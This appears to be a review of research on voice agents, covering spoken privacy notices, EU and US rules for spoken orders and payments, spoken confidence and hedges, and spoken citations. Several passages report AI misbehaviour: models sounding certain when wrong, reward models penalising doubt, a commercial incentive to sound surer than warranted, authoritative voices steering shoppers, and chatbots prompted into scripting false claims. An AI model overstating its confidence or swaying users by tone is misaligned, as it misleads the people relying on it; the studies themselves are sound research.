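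In the experiment, 160 people each watched videos of five notices and rated them on a five-point scale. They preferred notices that came before the request and used Alexa's usual voice. When the skill needed the data, people rated a notice that only informed the user highest (4.03), just above one that waited for permission (3.93). When the skill didn't need the data, they rated the notice that waited higher (3.93 versus 3.55), but across all the notices, waiting had no statistically significant effect. Adding a phone notification made no clear difference either.

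People didn't seem to mind being asked for permission. In both contexts, they rated the notice that waited for permission in Alexa's usual voice as the least inconvenient. They disagreed about frequency, with 63 wanting a notice only the first time they used a skill, 60 whenever a skill requested personal information, and 31 occasionally.

The experiment measured preferences, not whether the notices improved anyone's understanding or led anyone to refuse. Nobody had to share real data or wait for a notice to finish while trying to get something done. Users and experts disagreed about whether the notice should use a different voice. Using one cut the rating of the notice that waited for permission from 3.93 to about 3.3 in both contexts, but people might dislike a second voice and still find it easier to tell who is asking. A short sound that only Alexa's own software can play might suit both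 groups, if users learned what it meant.

### Whether hearing a request changes the answer

Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) measured choices about imaginary apps in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*. In their first experiment, 343 people in the UK read or listened to a permission request and rated how likely they were to accept it. The mildest requests were for details such as a first name, which the app would delete after the interaction. The most intrusive were for medical history or credit card information, which the app would share with companies worldwide and keep for ten years.

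People were much less willing to accept more intrusive requests, whether spoken or written. Only at the middle level of intrusiveness were they significantly less willing to accept a spoken request than a written one. They rated the two forms about equally easy to understand, but their written comments suggest that some had missed important details. One person who had heard the least intrusive request wanted to know how long the app would keep the data, although the request included this information. A person who had read it made the same mistake. Participants could replay the recording as often as they liked, so people in a busy kitchen would probably miss more.

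In the second experiment, 594 people listened to a request from a fitness app that lasted nearly 18 seconds, then clicked "Accept" or "Decline". With normal delivery, 87% accepted the mildest request, 40% the middle one and 25% the most intrusive. A spoken request of under 20 seconds can therefore contain enough information to change many people's answers. The versions differed in the data requested, its purpose, who would receive it and how long they would keep it, so the results don't show which of these details mattered.

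The researchers also tried speeding up either the word "Accept" or the word "Decline" by 20%. They expected people to favour the slower word, but found no significant preference for it. Acceptance was somewhat higher when either word was faster, but the increase was significant only after they combined the two groups, and they advise caution about it. Reading both options at the same speed is still sensible for an agent.

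### Short enough to hear, complete enough to inform

Some notices are long but uninformative. The ten-second warning in Sabir and colleagues' study used 28 words but referred only to "some personal information", and one participant asked for it to specify the home address. A notice could include that detail in 11 words: "The company behind this skill, not Amazon, wants your home address."

A good test for each detail is whether it could turn a yes into a no. Sharing medical history with companies worldwide would do that for many people, so the agent should mention it aloud. A postal address for complaints almost never would, and it is more useful in an email. If the details that pass this test take more than about 20 seconds to say, the agent should probably finish on a phone. Users in both studies showed a similar preference. In the experiments by Leschanowsky and colleagues, some people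 who heard the more intrusive requests asked for a written version or a link.

With this approach, companies can hide unwelcome facts in the written part, or neglect it. Seymour and colleagues cite research that found broken or problematic privacy policies for 36% of the skills that collected personal data in 2021. The written part should therefore contain only things that most people could safely ignore.

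### What European law requires for a spoken order

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), usually known as the Consumer Rights Directive, covers most purchases that consumers make from businesses at a distance. It lists 21 kinds of information the seller must provide where they apply, from the price to the complaints procedure. Reading them all aloud would take 84 seconds if each took ten words.

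Sellers can give a shorter list of information when the channel limits time or space, as a voice agent seems to. They must still provide at least the main features of the product, their identity, the total price, the right to cancel, the duration of the contract and, if it is open-ended, how to end it. They can provide the rest in another suitable way, such as on a website.

When a customer places an order electronically, the seller must also make them aware of the product, the total price and the length of any commitment directly before the order, so a price that the agent mentioned several minutes earlier isn't enough. The customer must explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges them to pay. On a website, this means a button with the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller gets this wrong, the order doesn't bind the customer.

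The directive doesn't specify what should replace the button in a conversation. "Shall I order your usual dog food?" looks risky, because neither the question nor a "yes" mentions paying. "Do you agree to order this and pay forty-two ninety-nine?" is much safer. The seller also has the burden of proving that it provided the required information, which is a good reason to keep a record of what the agent said.

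Telephone sales can face stricter rules. A seller that calls a customer must begin by identifying itself and saying that the call is commercial. Each member state can also decide that a spoken yes isn't enough, and that a telephone contract binds the customer only after they have signed the offer or sent written consent. It is less clear whether an order through a smart speaker would count as a telephone contract.

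The seller must also send a confirmation that the customer can store, such as an email, no later than delivery. For most goods, the customer then has 14 days from delivery to cancel without giving a reason. If the seller never told them about this right, they have a further 12 months. An amendment that took effect in June 2026 also requires sellers to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts made through an online interface. This addresses the same problem that Seymour and colleagues found in Alexa's permissions, which were easier to grant than to withdraw.

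The right to cancel doesn't cover hotel stays on specific dates, car rental or food that spoils quickly, and most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport. Someone who books a trip through a speaker may therefore have no legal right to cancel, and needs a fuller confirmation than someone who orders dog food. The rule about acknowledging payment still applies to passenger transport, so it would cover a taxi ordered by voice.

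### What US law accepts

US federal rules depend more on how the sale happens and how the customer pays. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, covers telephone sales campaigns. When a customer pays by a method without the legal protections of an ordinary credit or debit card, a spoken agreement counts under the rule if the seller records it. The recording must show that the customer received a set list of details and agreed to pay.

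The rule is stricter when a seller already has the customer's account number and a free trial will turn into a paid service. The customer has to give at least the last four digits of the account number, and the seller must record the whole call. This is a legal version of making users supply a detail instead of just saying yes. The rule normally wouldn't apply when someone asks their own speaker for dog food, because they haven't received a sales call. It matters more for AI agents that phone people to sell things.

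The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell subscriptions over the internet to disclose the terms clearly and get the customer's express informed consent before charging them. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent. That case concerned sign-ups on screens, but the Act covers all internet sales of subscriptions, so it probably applies when a customer says "order more" to a voice agent and that starts a monthly delivery.

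The E-SIGN Act of 2000 makes electronic contracts and signatures valid. Its definition of an electronic signature includes a sound, so a customer can in principle sign a contract by saying yes. But if another law requires the seller to give a consumer something in writing, speech or a recording of it generally can't replace the document, so a voice agent has to send it another way.

The clearest rules for smart speakers come from Nacha, which governs direct payments between US bank accounts. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) explains that a company could once get oral authorisation for a bank debit only by telephone, and that new rules extended this to home assistants. Nacha's *Meaningful Modernization* names Alexa and Siri. For a single payment, the company must either record the customer's authorisation or send written notice before the payment settles, and keep the recording or notice for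 two years. For regular payments, it must keep a recording and send the customer a copy of the authorisation. If the conversation is over the internet, the company must also protect the banking details with encryption or a secure session.

The category of a spoken payment depends on the device used to authorise it. Nacha's *Voice Payments* (2022) classes a payment authorised through a smart speaker as an internet payment, whereas the same words in a phone call would authorise a telephone payment.

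A recording is of little use if the agent left out something important. According to Nacha (2025), an authorisation to debit a consumer's account needs seven pieces of information, and companies often omit some of them. The table compares these seven items with the telemarketing rule's list for recorded agreements and the shorter European list.

| Detail | EU, limited time | US telemarketing | Nacha |
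|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seller's identity | Yes | Under a separate rule | No |
| Amount | Total price | Yes | Yes, or how to work it out |
| One payment or several | Duration of the contract | If more than one | Yes |
| Date of payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account to charge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the agreement | No | Yes | Yes |
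| Phone number for questions | No | Yes | No |
| How to cancel or revoke | Yes | No | Yes |

The European list mostly helps the customer decide whether to buy, while the American lists are more useful for settling a later dispute about whether the customer authorised a particular payment.

### A model confirmation

No ordinary purchase would fall under all of these rules, since Nacha's apply to US bank accounts and the directive protects consumers in Europe. But a confirmation that satisfies all three columns shows the most that an agent might have to say. Here is one for the dog food, with payment from a bank account:

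> "Sam Lee, today is Monday, December seventh. This is a single order from Hill Road Pets for one fifteen-kilo bag of adult chicken dog food, delivered to your home on Thursday. The total, with tax and delivery, is forty-two dollars and ninety-nine cents. The shop will take one payment tomorrow from your checking account ending four four seven one. For questions, or to stop the payment before six this evening, call five five five, zero one four two. You can also cancel by phone or email for any reason until fourteen days after delivery, and send the bag back. Please say 'I agree to pay' or 'no'. Do you want to place this order and pay forty-two ninety-nine?"

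This is 117 words long and takes 47 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, or 39 seconds at 180, the pace Leschanowsky and colleagues cite as best for remembering information. Either is too long for a $43 purchase, and many listeners would stop paying attention before hearing about the right to cancel. Reading it aloud also reveals the customer's name and part of an account number to everyone in the room.

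Much of the length comes from the bank payment. If the customer pays by card, the agent can drop those details and still meet the European requirements:

> "The order is for one fifteen-kilo bag of adult chicken dog food from Hill Road Pets. It's a one-time purchase, not a subscription. You can cancel by phone or email for any reason until fourteen days after delivery. The total with tax and delivery is forty-two ninety-nine. Do you agree to order it and pay, yes or no?"

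This version has 55 words and takes 22 seconds to say at the slower speed, or 18 at the faster one. It still takes about twice as long as a question that covers only the product, seller, address and price, mostly because it also mentions the right to cancel and says that the order won't repeat. The shop would also need to put the remaining information on its website and email a confirmation before the dog food arrives.

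Customers who pay from a US bank account can keep the conversation short by setting up a standing authorisation, which Nacha allows. The customer agrees in advance to the terms for future payments, then starts each one with a separate instruction. On a website, the customer could read and accept the account details and the way to revoke permission. The agent would then only have to confirm the order aloud.

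## Whether spoken confidence and hedges change reliance

When a voice agent asks for confirmation, it can say exactly what it is about to order without saying how sure it is that it chose correctly. Suppose it found two similar bags of dog food in the order history and is 70% sure that the user wants the larger one. If it tells the user how sure it is, the user might listen more carefully to the size. But the user might also reject a correct order, or respond no differently.

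An agent can express doubt in three ways:

- A stated probability, such as "I'm 70 percent sure this is your usual bag". If the agent is right about 70% of the times it says this, its confidence is calibrated.
- A verbal hedge, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure".
- An uncertain tone, such as a pause, an "uh" or a rising pitch.

A stated probability is the easiest expression of confidence to check against a record. Verbal hedges are vaguer. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, point out that people use them to soften criticism or invite someone else's input as well as to express doubt. In "I think it's a little odd", "I think" can signal doubt or simply answer the question "What do you think?"

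### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A user shows trust by rating an agent highly in a survey and reliance by letting it place an order. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead, because someone who accepts everything from an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% across four ways of presenting an AI's advice, but almost entirely because people agreed with the AI more often. They became no better at telling good advice from bad. Testing whether a hedge helps therefore requires measuring both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept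 wrong ones.

### Confidence and evidence read aloud

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured this for speech in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They hired 525 online workers, 75 for each of seven conditions. Each worker judged 40 answers from an assistant called Norby to questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the answers were right. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer did not change their pay.

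In one condition, Norby gave only the answer. In another, it also stated a calibrated probability, as in "I am 41 percent confident that the answer is two." The other five conditions added evidence from Wikipedia, either a single sentence, a longer passage or a summary the researchers wrote. Accuracy here is the percentage of answers that workers correctly accepted or rejected, excluding the first four questions, which were practice.

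| What the worker received | Accuracy | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer alone | 57.2% | 10.2 seconds |
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% | 9.4 seconds |
| The same, plus one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 24.3 seconds |
| The same, plus a one-sentence summary | 71.3% | 24.4 seconds |
| The same, plus a long passage | 70.4% | 44.9 seconds |
| On screen, with one sentence of evidence | 74.7% | 10.4 seconds |
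| On screen, with a long passage | 77.6% | 16.1 seconds |

Stating the confidence raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points and took no extra time, because people decided faster. One sentence of evidence added another 7.5 points but took 15 seconds longer. The long passage did best on screen, but in speech it was not significantly better than confidence alone. Nearly 65% of listeners thought it was too long, whereas over 85% of those who read the same words thought the length was right. The summary was as short as the single sentence and contained more facts, but it also wasn't significantly better than confidence alone.

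People still accepted 40% of the wrong answers when they heard the confidence and 34% when they also heard one sentence of evidence. Since half of the answers were right, these figures imply that people accepted about 76% of the right answers in the first case and 85% in the second. The evidence therefore helped people recognise right answers somewhat more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the evidence. Every condition with evidence also included the stated confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article, so the extra 7.5 points may come from the evidence sentence, the name of the source or the combination.

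In some of the mistakes, people ignored the stated confidence. When asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, Norby said it was 37% confident that the answer was Saint Anthony of Padua, then read out a sentence about his origins and religious order. The sentence didn't mention adoption, and anyone who accepted every answer with 37% confidence would expect to lose about four cents each time. Yet plausible evidence that didn't answer the question accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors in the conditions with evidence. Most of the rest involved evidence that repeated words from the question. For example, Norby said that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and supported this with a sentence saying that the two leagues have 15 teams each, 30 in total.

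The workers' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. At least 80% of workers in every condition that included the confidence said the responses had helped them decide, compared with half of those who heard only the answer. Yet accuracy across the conditions with the confidence ranged from 68% to 78%. A company that used customer surveys to choose its confirmation style could easily miss differences of this size.

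These results come from a 2020 system answering other people's trivia questions, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The effects may differ in size with an assistant that is nearly always right. The finding that listeners can use a short piece of evidence but not a long one seems more likely to hold for newer systems, since it depends on listeners rather than on the system.

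### Sounding unsure

Among the workers who heard only Norby's answers and offered a useful suggestion, about half wanted its voice to change with its certainty. Listeners would probably notice such a change. Paige and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were unsure of an answer took longer to reply and used more rising intonation, and listeners correctly took these as signs of doubt.

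Synthetic voices can produce the same impression. Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, made 27 versions of each of eight sentences, varying the pitch, the speaking rate and the position of an "uh". They analysed ratings from 34 listeners on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident". The voice sounded most confident when it was low, fast and had no "uh", and least confident when it was high and slow with an "uh" in the middle of the sentence. The "uh" made the biggest difference. Listeners rated only how the voice sounded and did not have to decide whether to believe it.

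*From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) measured decisions. Participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 12 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants got each night's forecast as speech, text or a chart. Some versions of the forecast contained hedges such as "might" and "could potentially". The voice meant to sound uncertain also paused before numbers, slowed down on numbers and hedges, and lowered its pitch slightly.

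In the first experiment, with 109 people, those who heard the forecast rated it more trustworthy than those who read it or saw a chart did, but they took more risks than those who saw a chart. In the second, with 396 people, participants again rated speech more trustworthy than charts, but the difference in risk-taking disappeared. Trust clearly differed from reliance here, because people gave speech higher ratings without making better decisions.

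Within speech, the hedges and vocal changes had no measurable effect on decisions, even when the voice rose as it would in a question. When Stokes and colleagues combined speech, text and charts in the second experiment, people were slightly more cautious with the vaguer forecasts, but the researchers had found no such difference in the first experiment.

The uncertain voice probably had so little effect for two reasons. Every forecast gave the most likely temperature and a range with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, so "might" added nothing people couldn't work out from the numbers. The voice may also have sounded both doubtful and confident. Stokes and colleagues lowered its pitch to suggest doubt, because a higher pitch can sound like emphasis, but Kirkland's listeners heard a lower pitch as more confident.

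An agent's voice may influence people more when they have little other information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether female synthetic voices in Mandarin could steer 36 people towards a particular option. An authoritative voice increased the proportion who chose that option from 22.7% to 77.3% when judging answers to questions, and from 2.9% to 61.7% when shopping. People often didn't notice the manipulation. These large effects need replication because the sample was small, but they suggest that a confident tone can persuade people to choose a product even when the agent has no better information about it.

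Tone can also mislead by accident. A voice agent may take two seconds to reply because it is waiting for a shop's software, and a listener used to human conversation may take the pause for doubt. Tone is also still difficult to control deliberately. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (April 2026) found that voice models had widespread trouble with even basic changes in vocal delivery. An agent that needs to express doubt about an order should therefore put it into words.

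### Hedges in written answers

The best evidence on hedges such as "I'm not sure" comes from written answers, so it applies only indirectly to speech, where a listener can't go back over the words.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, half the answers contained a hedge. When the hedge was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

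Kim and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Accuracy probably improved because the hedges prompted participants to consult other sources, which were available to them. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study of only six people in which "I'm not sure" raised how often people opened the cited source from 30% to 70%. Someone with wet hands and no screen can't easily check a source, so a spoken hedge may create doubt that the user has no way to resolve.

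Hedges work much better when they match whether the answer is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), players of a game could either accept an AI's answer about a capital city or look it up later. Accepting a right answer earned a point, and accepting a wrong one lost a point. When the AI sounded sure only of right answers and unsure only of wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds.

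In another version, the AI gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and players accepted them 73% of the time. In the remaining rounds, the AI's wording again matched its accuracy, but players made the correct choice only 86% of the time. When the AI had instead hedged on five right answers, players recovered to 98%, so false confidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying.

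Zhou and colleagues also found that people treated a statement with no expression of confidence or doubt as a confident one. Participants said they would rely on "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm sure it's...". By the same logic, an agent that asks "Shall I order your usual dog food?" without mentioning any doubt implies that it knows which dog food is usual.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. It also cites a finding that people respond more to a system's observed accuracy than to its stated confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that an on-screen display of an AI's uncertainty about individual words made people agree with it more but didn't help them find its errors. People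 may see the display as a sign of openness and become less careful.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A hedge usually makes people more cautious, but whether that caution improves their decisions depends on whether the hedged answers are the wrong ones and whether people have another way to check.

### Whether an agent's doubt matches its errors

A language model has an internal probability for the words it produces, can give a probability when asked, and may hedge unprompted. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals aren't interchangeable. A model with accurate internal probabilities can still attach "I'm 95 percent sure" to nearly everything.

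Older models often sounded certain when they were wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and found that 47% of the answers they gave with expressions of certainty were wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default, although explicit instructions or further training improved them.

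This may be partly because companies train models on human preferences. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, which learns to score answers as human raters would. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A model trained to earn high scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe, whereas an agent that handles payments should be more likely to explain it.

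All of these results concern text. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) tested four openly available audio-language models. When the models had to answer in their own words, the best measures of uncertainty scored just under 0.70 at separating wrong answers from right ones. This means that, given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the measure assigns more uncertainty to the wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for deciding when to ask the user a question, but much too weak to justify making a payment without asking.

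Grace and Wang measured the models' uncertainty from the outside, for instance by sampling several answers and checking how much they agreed, but didn't test whether the models sounded less sure when they were wrong. There seems to be no published test of this for the leading commercial voice agents either, so users have no particular reason to treat an agent's "I think" as strong evidence that its answer is less likely to be right.

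### Doubts about an order

These experiments tested whether people believed an answer or a forecast, and what they did with it. In none of them did an agent ask for permission to act. The shopping choices in the Mandarin study come closest, but choosing between products differs from approving an order that is about to go through. Shoppers also know things the trivia players didn't, such as which dog they have, and may remember the size of the last bag, so they could be better at catching errors than Norby's listeners were.

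A single statement of confidence is less useful for an order than for a trivia answer, because an order has several details that could each be wrong. If the product, quantity, seller, address and card are each 96% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole order is about 82% likely to be right. An agent that said "I'm 82 percent sure about this order" would be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which detail to check.

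A hedge can also lead users to reject orders for things they wanted. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 orders right, and users accept right and wrong orders at the rates González and colleagues found with one sentence of evidence. Users would stop 33 of the 50 wrong orders but also reject about 141 right ones, roughly four for each mistake prevented. This is still a good trade by Skantze's measure, in which a misunderstanding was about 17 times as bad as having to recover a rejected detail. Users of a mostly reliable agent would probably learn to reject fewer right orders, although they might accept more wrong ones too. Rejected orders cost the company sales, so it also has a reason to make its agent sound surer than it is.

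People also need practice to learn what an agent's hedges mean. In the game with accurate language, most players needed about 20 rounds, with feedback after each one, before they used the hedges almost perfectly. Someone who buys dog food every three weeks would need more than a year to hear 20 confirmations.

An agent that is unsure which bag the user wants should therefore probably ask for the size, so the user doesn't have to interpret a confidence figure or a tone of voice. If the agent is unsure about something the user can't answer from memory, such as whether a seller is genuine, it could send the details to the user's phone and leave the order in the basket.

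## Whether naming a source aloud changes what people believe

An agent can also support what it says by naming its source. Suppose a user asks what to feed a twelve-year-old dog. The agent replies, "According to Eastfield Animal Hospital, older dogs need fewer calories," and then suggests a particular dog food. The user has to decide how much weight to give the hospital's claim, probably knowing only the hospital's name.

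### What a spoken citation leaves out

A written answer usually links to its source, so the reader can open the page, see who wrote it and when, and check whether it supports the answer. They can also compare it with other pages and return to it later. A listener gets only the source's name, which is useful if they know the organisation and the agent has named the right one and represented it accurately.

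Any of these conditions can fail. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Alexa had begun an answer with "From fullfact.org" and then said that a research facility in Alaska had produced the recent northern lights. The Full Fact page had debunked this claim. Alexa soon stopped making the errors Full Fact had reported, but Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes new ones, which Alexa credited to other fact checkers. A broader study by 22 public broadcasters found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

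The correct name of a source can also mean little to a listener. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers about elections, 48.2% of which cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Because the answers were written, a suspicious reader could at least have used the link to look up the site.

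Readers don't necessarily use these advantages. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared a chatbot without citations to four versions that displayed them in different ways. It found only limited differences in how people behaved and how credible they found the answers. But people who saw the sources in a permanent sidebar agreed more with the claims about their topic. Even on a screen, a citation can make an answer more persuasive without leading anyone to check it.

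### How often assistants name a source

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, asked an Amazon Echo Plus 1,112 questions over two weeks in late 2019. They took each day's 20 most popular new search topics from Google and asked about each in four ways, such as "What happened to...?" and "What is new with...?" They used a synthetic voice to ask the questions and software to transcribe Alexa's spoken replies.

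When Alexa understood a question, 60.4% of its answers had no identifiable source, and another 14.6% said only that it couldn't find anything. Excluding the answers where it found nothing, about 71% had no identifiable source. Wikipedia supplied 18.6% of all answers to understood questions and news organisations 1.4%, even though the questions were about current topics.

A missing source didn't usually mean a false answer. Alexa gave relevant answers to 556 of the questions it understood, and 553 of those answers were accurate. More often, it answered the wrong question. When the researchers asked what had happened at Popeyes, a restaurant chain where a man had died in a dispute over a chicken sandwich, Alexa talked about the cartoon character Popeye. Any listener would notice that mistake, but a mix-up between two similar medicines or two sizes of dog food would be harder to catch, and hearing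 the source's title might reveal the error.

In *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*, Bérubé (2021) tested voice assistants with 60 questions about chronic illnesses and got very different results. On speakers without a screen, Google's assistant answered all 60 with a source. Amazon's answered 45 and gave no source for four of them, and Apple's answered 13 and gave no source for seven. But the experimenters looked up the speakers' sources in the user accounts, so a listener may not have heard them. The questions were also about health, not news, so the results don't show that Alexa had started naming its sources more often.

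These tests predate assistants built on large language models. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested newer systems, but on written answers. Bridgman and Owen asked four AI models about Canadian news stories, with web search on for 140 articles. About half of the answers (52%) linked to a Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. If a voice agent read these answers aloud and skipped the links, listeners would hear a Canadian source named in 28% of them. Without web search, 92% of the answers that showed some knowledge of a story gave no source.

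### The same answer, heard or read

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2023; in print 2024) tested how much a missing source matters to listeners. They ran two experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 participants. In each experiment, half the participants heard recordings of Alexa's voice that they believed were answers from a new smart speaker. The other half read the same words as a search result.

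Each person got six answers: two about health, two about facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two about what to do in a situation. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other contained something false, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Each answer named a credible source (such as a public authority or broadcaster), a less credible one (such as a commercial website or lifestyle magazine), or none. People then rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a seven-point scale.

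Listeners rated the answers slightly more credible than readers did, averaging 5.66 against 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 against 5.54 in the second. These differences equal 0.26 and 0.25 standard deviations (*d*). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if hearing the answers made no difference.

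False statements also hurt credibility less when people heard them than when they read them. A false statement lowered the rating by an estimated 0.57 points for readers and 0.36 for listeners in the first experiment, and by 0.50 and 0.31 in the second. Neither group was very critical, since even the false answers averaged above 5 out of 7.

The results for missing sources are less clear:

| Source named | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
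|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| None | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

In the first experiment, readers rated an answer lower if it had no source, but listeners didn't. In the second, neither group did, and the overall test for a difference between speech and text wasn't significant (*p* = 0.17). However, the paper's table of model estimates for the second experiment shows a drop in readers' ratings and a significant difference between readers and listeners (*p* = 0.006). These figures are hard to reconcile, so it remains uncertain whether readers care more than listeners about a missing source. In both experiments, listeners rated an answer with no source about as highly as one with a credible source.

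In the first experiment, the source's reputation had more effect on people who were less interested in the topic. So did the accuracy of the answer, although Gaiser and Utz had expected accuracy to matter more to people who were more interested. The effect of missing sources also differed more between speech and text among less interested people, but this last result didn't recur in the second experiment (*p* = 0.69).

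Naming a source changed what people believed, but only a little. Participants rated the credible sources about two points higher than the less credible ones, yet in the first experiment, replacing one with the other changed belief in the answer by only 0.35 points for readers and 0.40 for listeners. Among listeners, naming a credible source did not raise belief compared with naming none, but naming a less credible one lowered it. A company that wants people to believe its agent would therefore do best to name only credible sources, or none.

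Participants rated recordings while doing nothing else, and none of them had to act on an answer. Gaiser and Utz suspect that people would be even less critical at home, where they often do something else while listening. The text group saw only one result at a time, which was a fair way to isolate the effect of sound. People using a real search engine can compare several results, so the practical difference between a speaker and a search page may be larger.

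### Voice, conversation and novelty

Other experiments suggest that the effect of hearing a statement on belief varies, and the voice's accent can matter. In one comparison, American students who rarely used voice assistants rated statements as more accurate in a British synthetic voice than in an American one, while regular users rated the two about the same.

NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes an experiment that found false claims less persuasive when the voice's personality resembled the listener's. Its 401 participants heard false claims about COVID-19 from voices that differed in pitch, speed and volume, so that some sounded more outgoing than others. Afterwards, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard a voice with a personality like their own. The researchers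 think people listened more carefully to a similar voice and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. They hadn't predicted this result and want it replicated before anyone applies it.

Real assistants also hold a conversation, which the German recordings didn't. The earlier research that Gaiser and Utz review doesn't clearly show what difference this makes. In one study, people felt more positive about an assistant when they spoke to it than when they typed. In another, people did less mental processing with a typed assistant than with a spoken one, which seems to conflict with the idea that people think less when they listen. A third, on messaging apps, found no significant difference in credibility between audio and text.

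Speech may have more influence when the subject is new. *Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 984 people, who read or heard the advantages and disadvantages of unfamiliar technologies such as vaccine strips and a power mat. In the first experiment, listeners rated the benefits 2.37 points higher than the risks on nine-point scales, and readers rated them 1.62 points higher. The second found a similar pattern and suggested that it arose partly because listening gave people more positive feelings about the technologies. In the third, the difference appeared again for new technologies but not for nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, on which people already had opinions.

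The speakers were people, so a synthetic voice might have a different effect. If the finding carries over, hearing a voice agent describe a newly invented pet feeder could make it seem better than reading the same words would, even if the agent mentioned the drawbacks. The effect would be small for a familiar product, such as the household's usual dog food.

### False claims from current voice chatbots

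How often assistants give false answers matters if listeners are slightly less likely to reject them. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper on how assistants influence opinion, cites older tests that found error rates of about 13% for Google's assistant, 22% for Alexa, 30% for Siri and 48% for Cortana.

In *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard tested three newer systems, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+, on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. For each claim, one prompt asked whether it was true, one assumed that it was, and one asked for a radio-style script presenting it as fact. Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none.

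Most of these failures came from the radio scripts. One of the two chatbots produced ten of the 20 and the other nine, though the article is inconsistent about which was which. This is a serious problem if someone wants to spread propaganda, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbots respond to a user who sincerely wants an answer. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, each failed on only one of the 20 claims (5%) when the question was neutral. Alexa+ therefore did better by one claim on the kind of question most people ask, which is too small a difference to rank the three.

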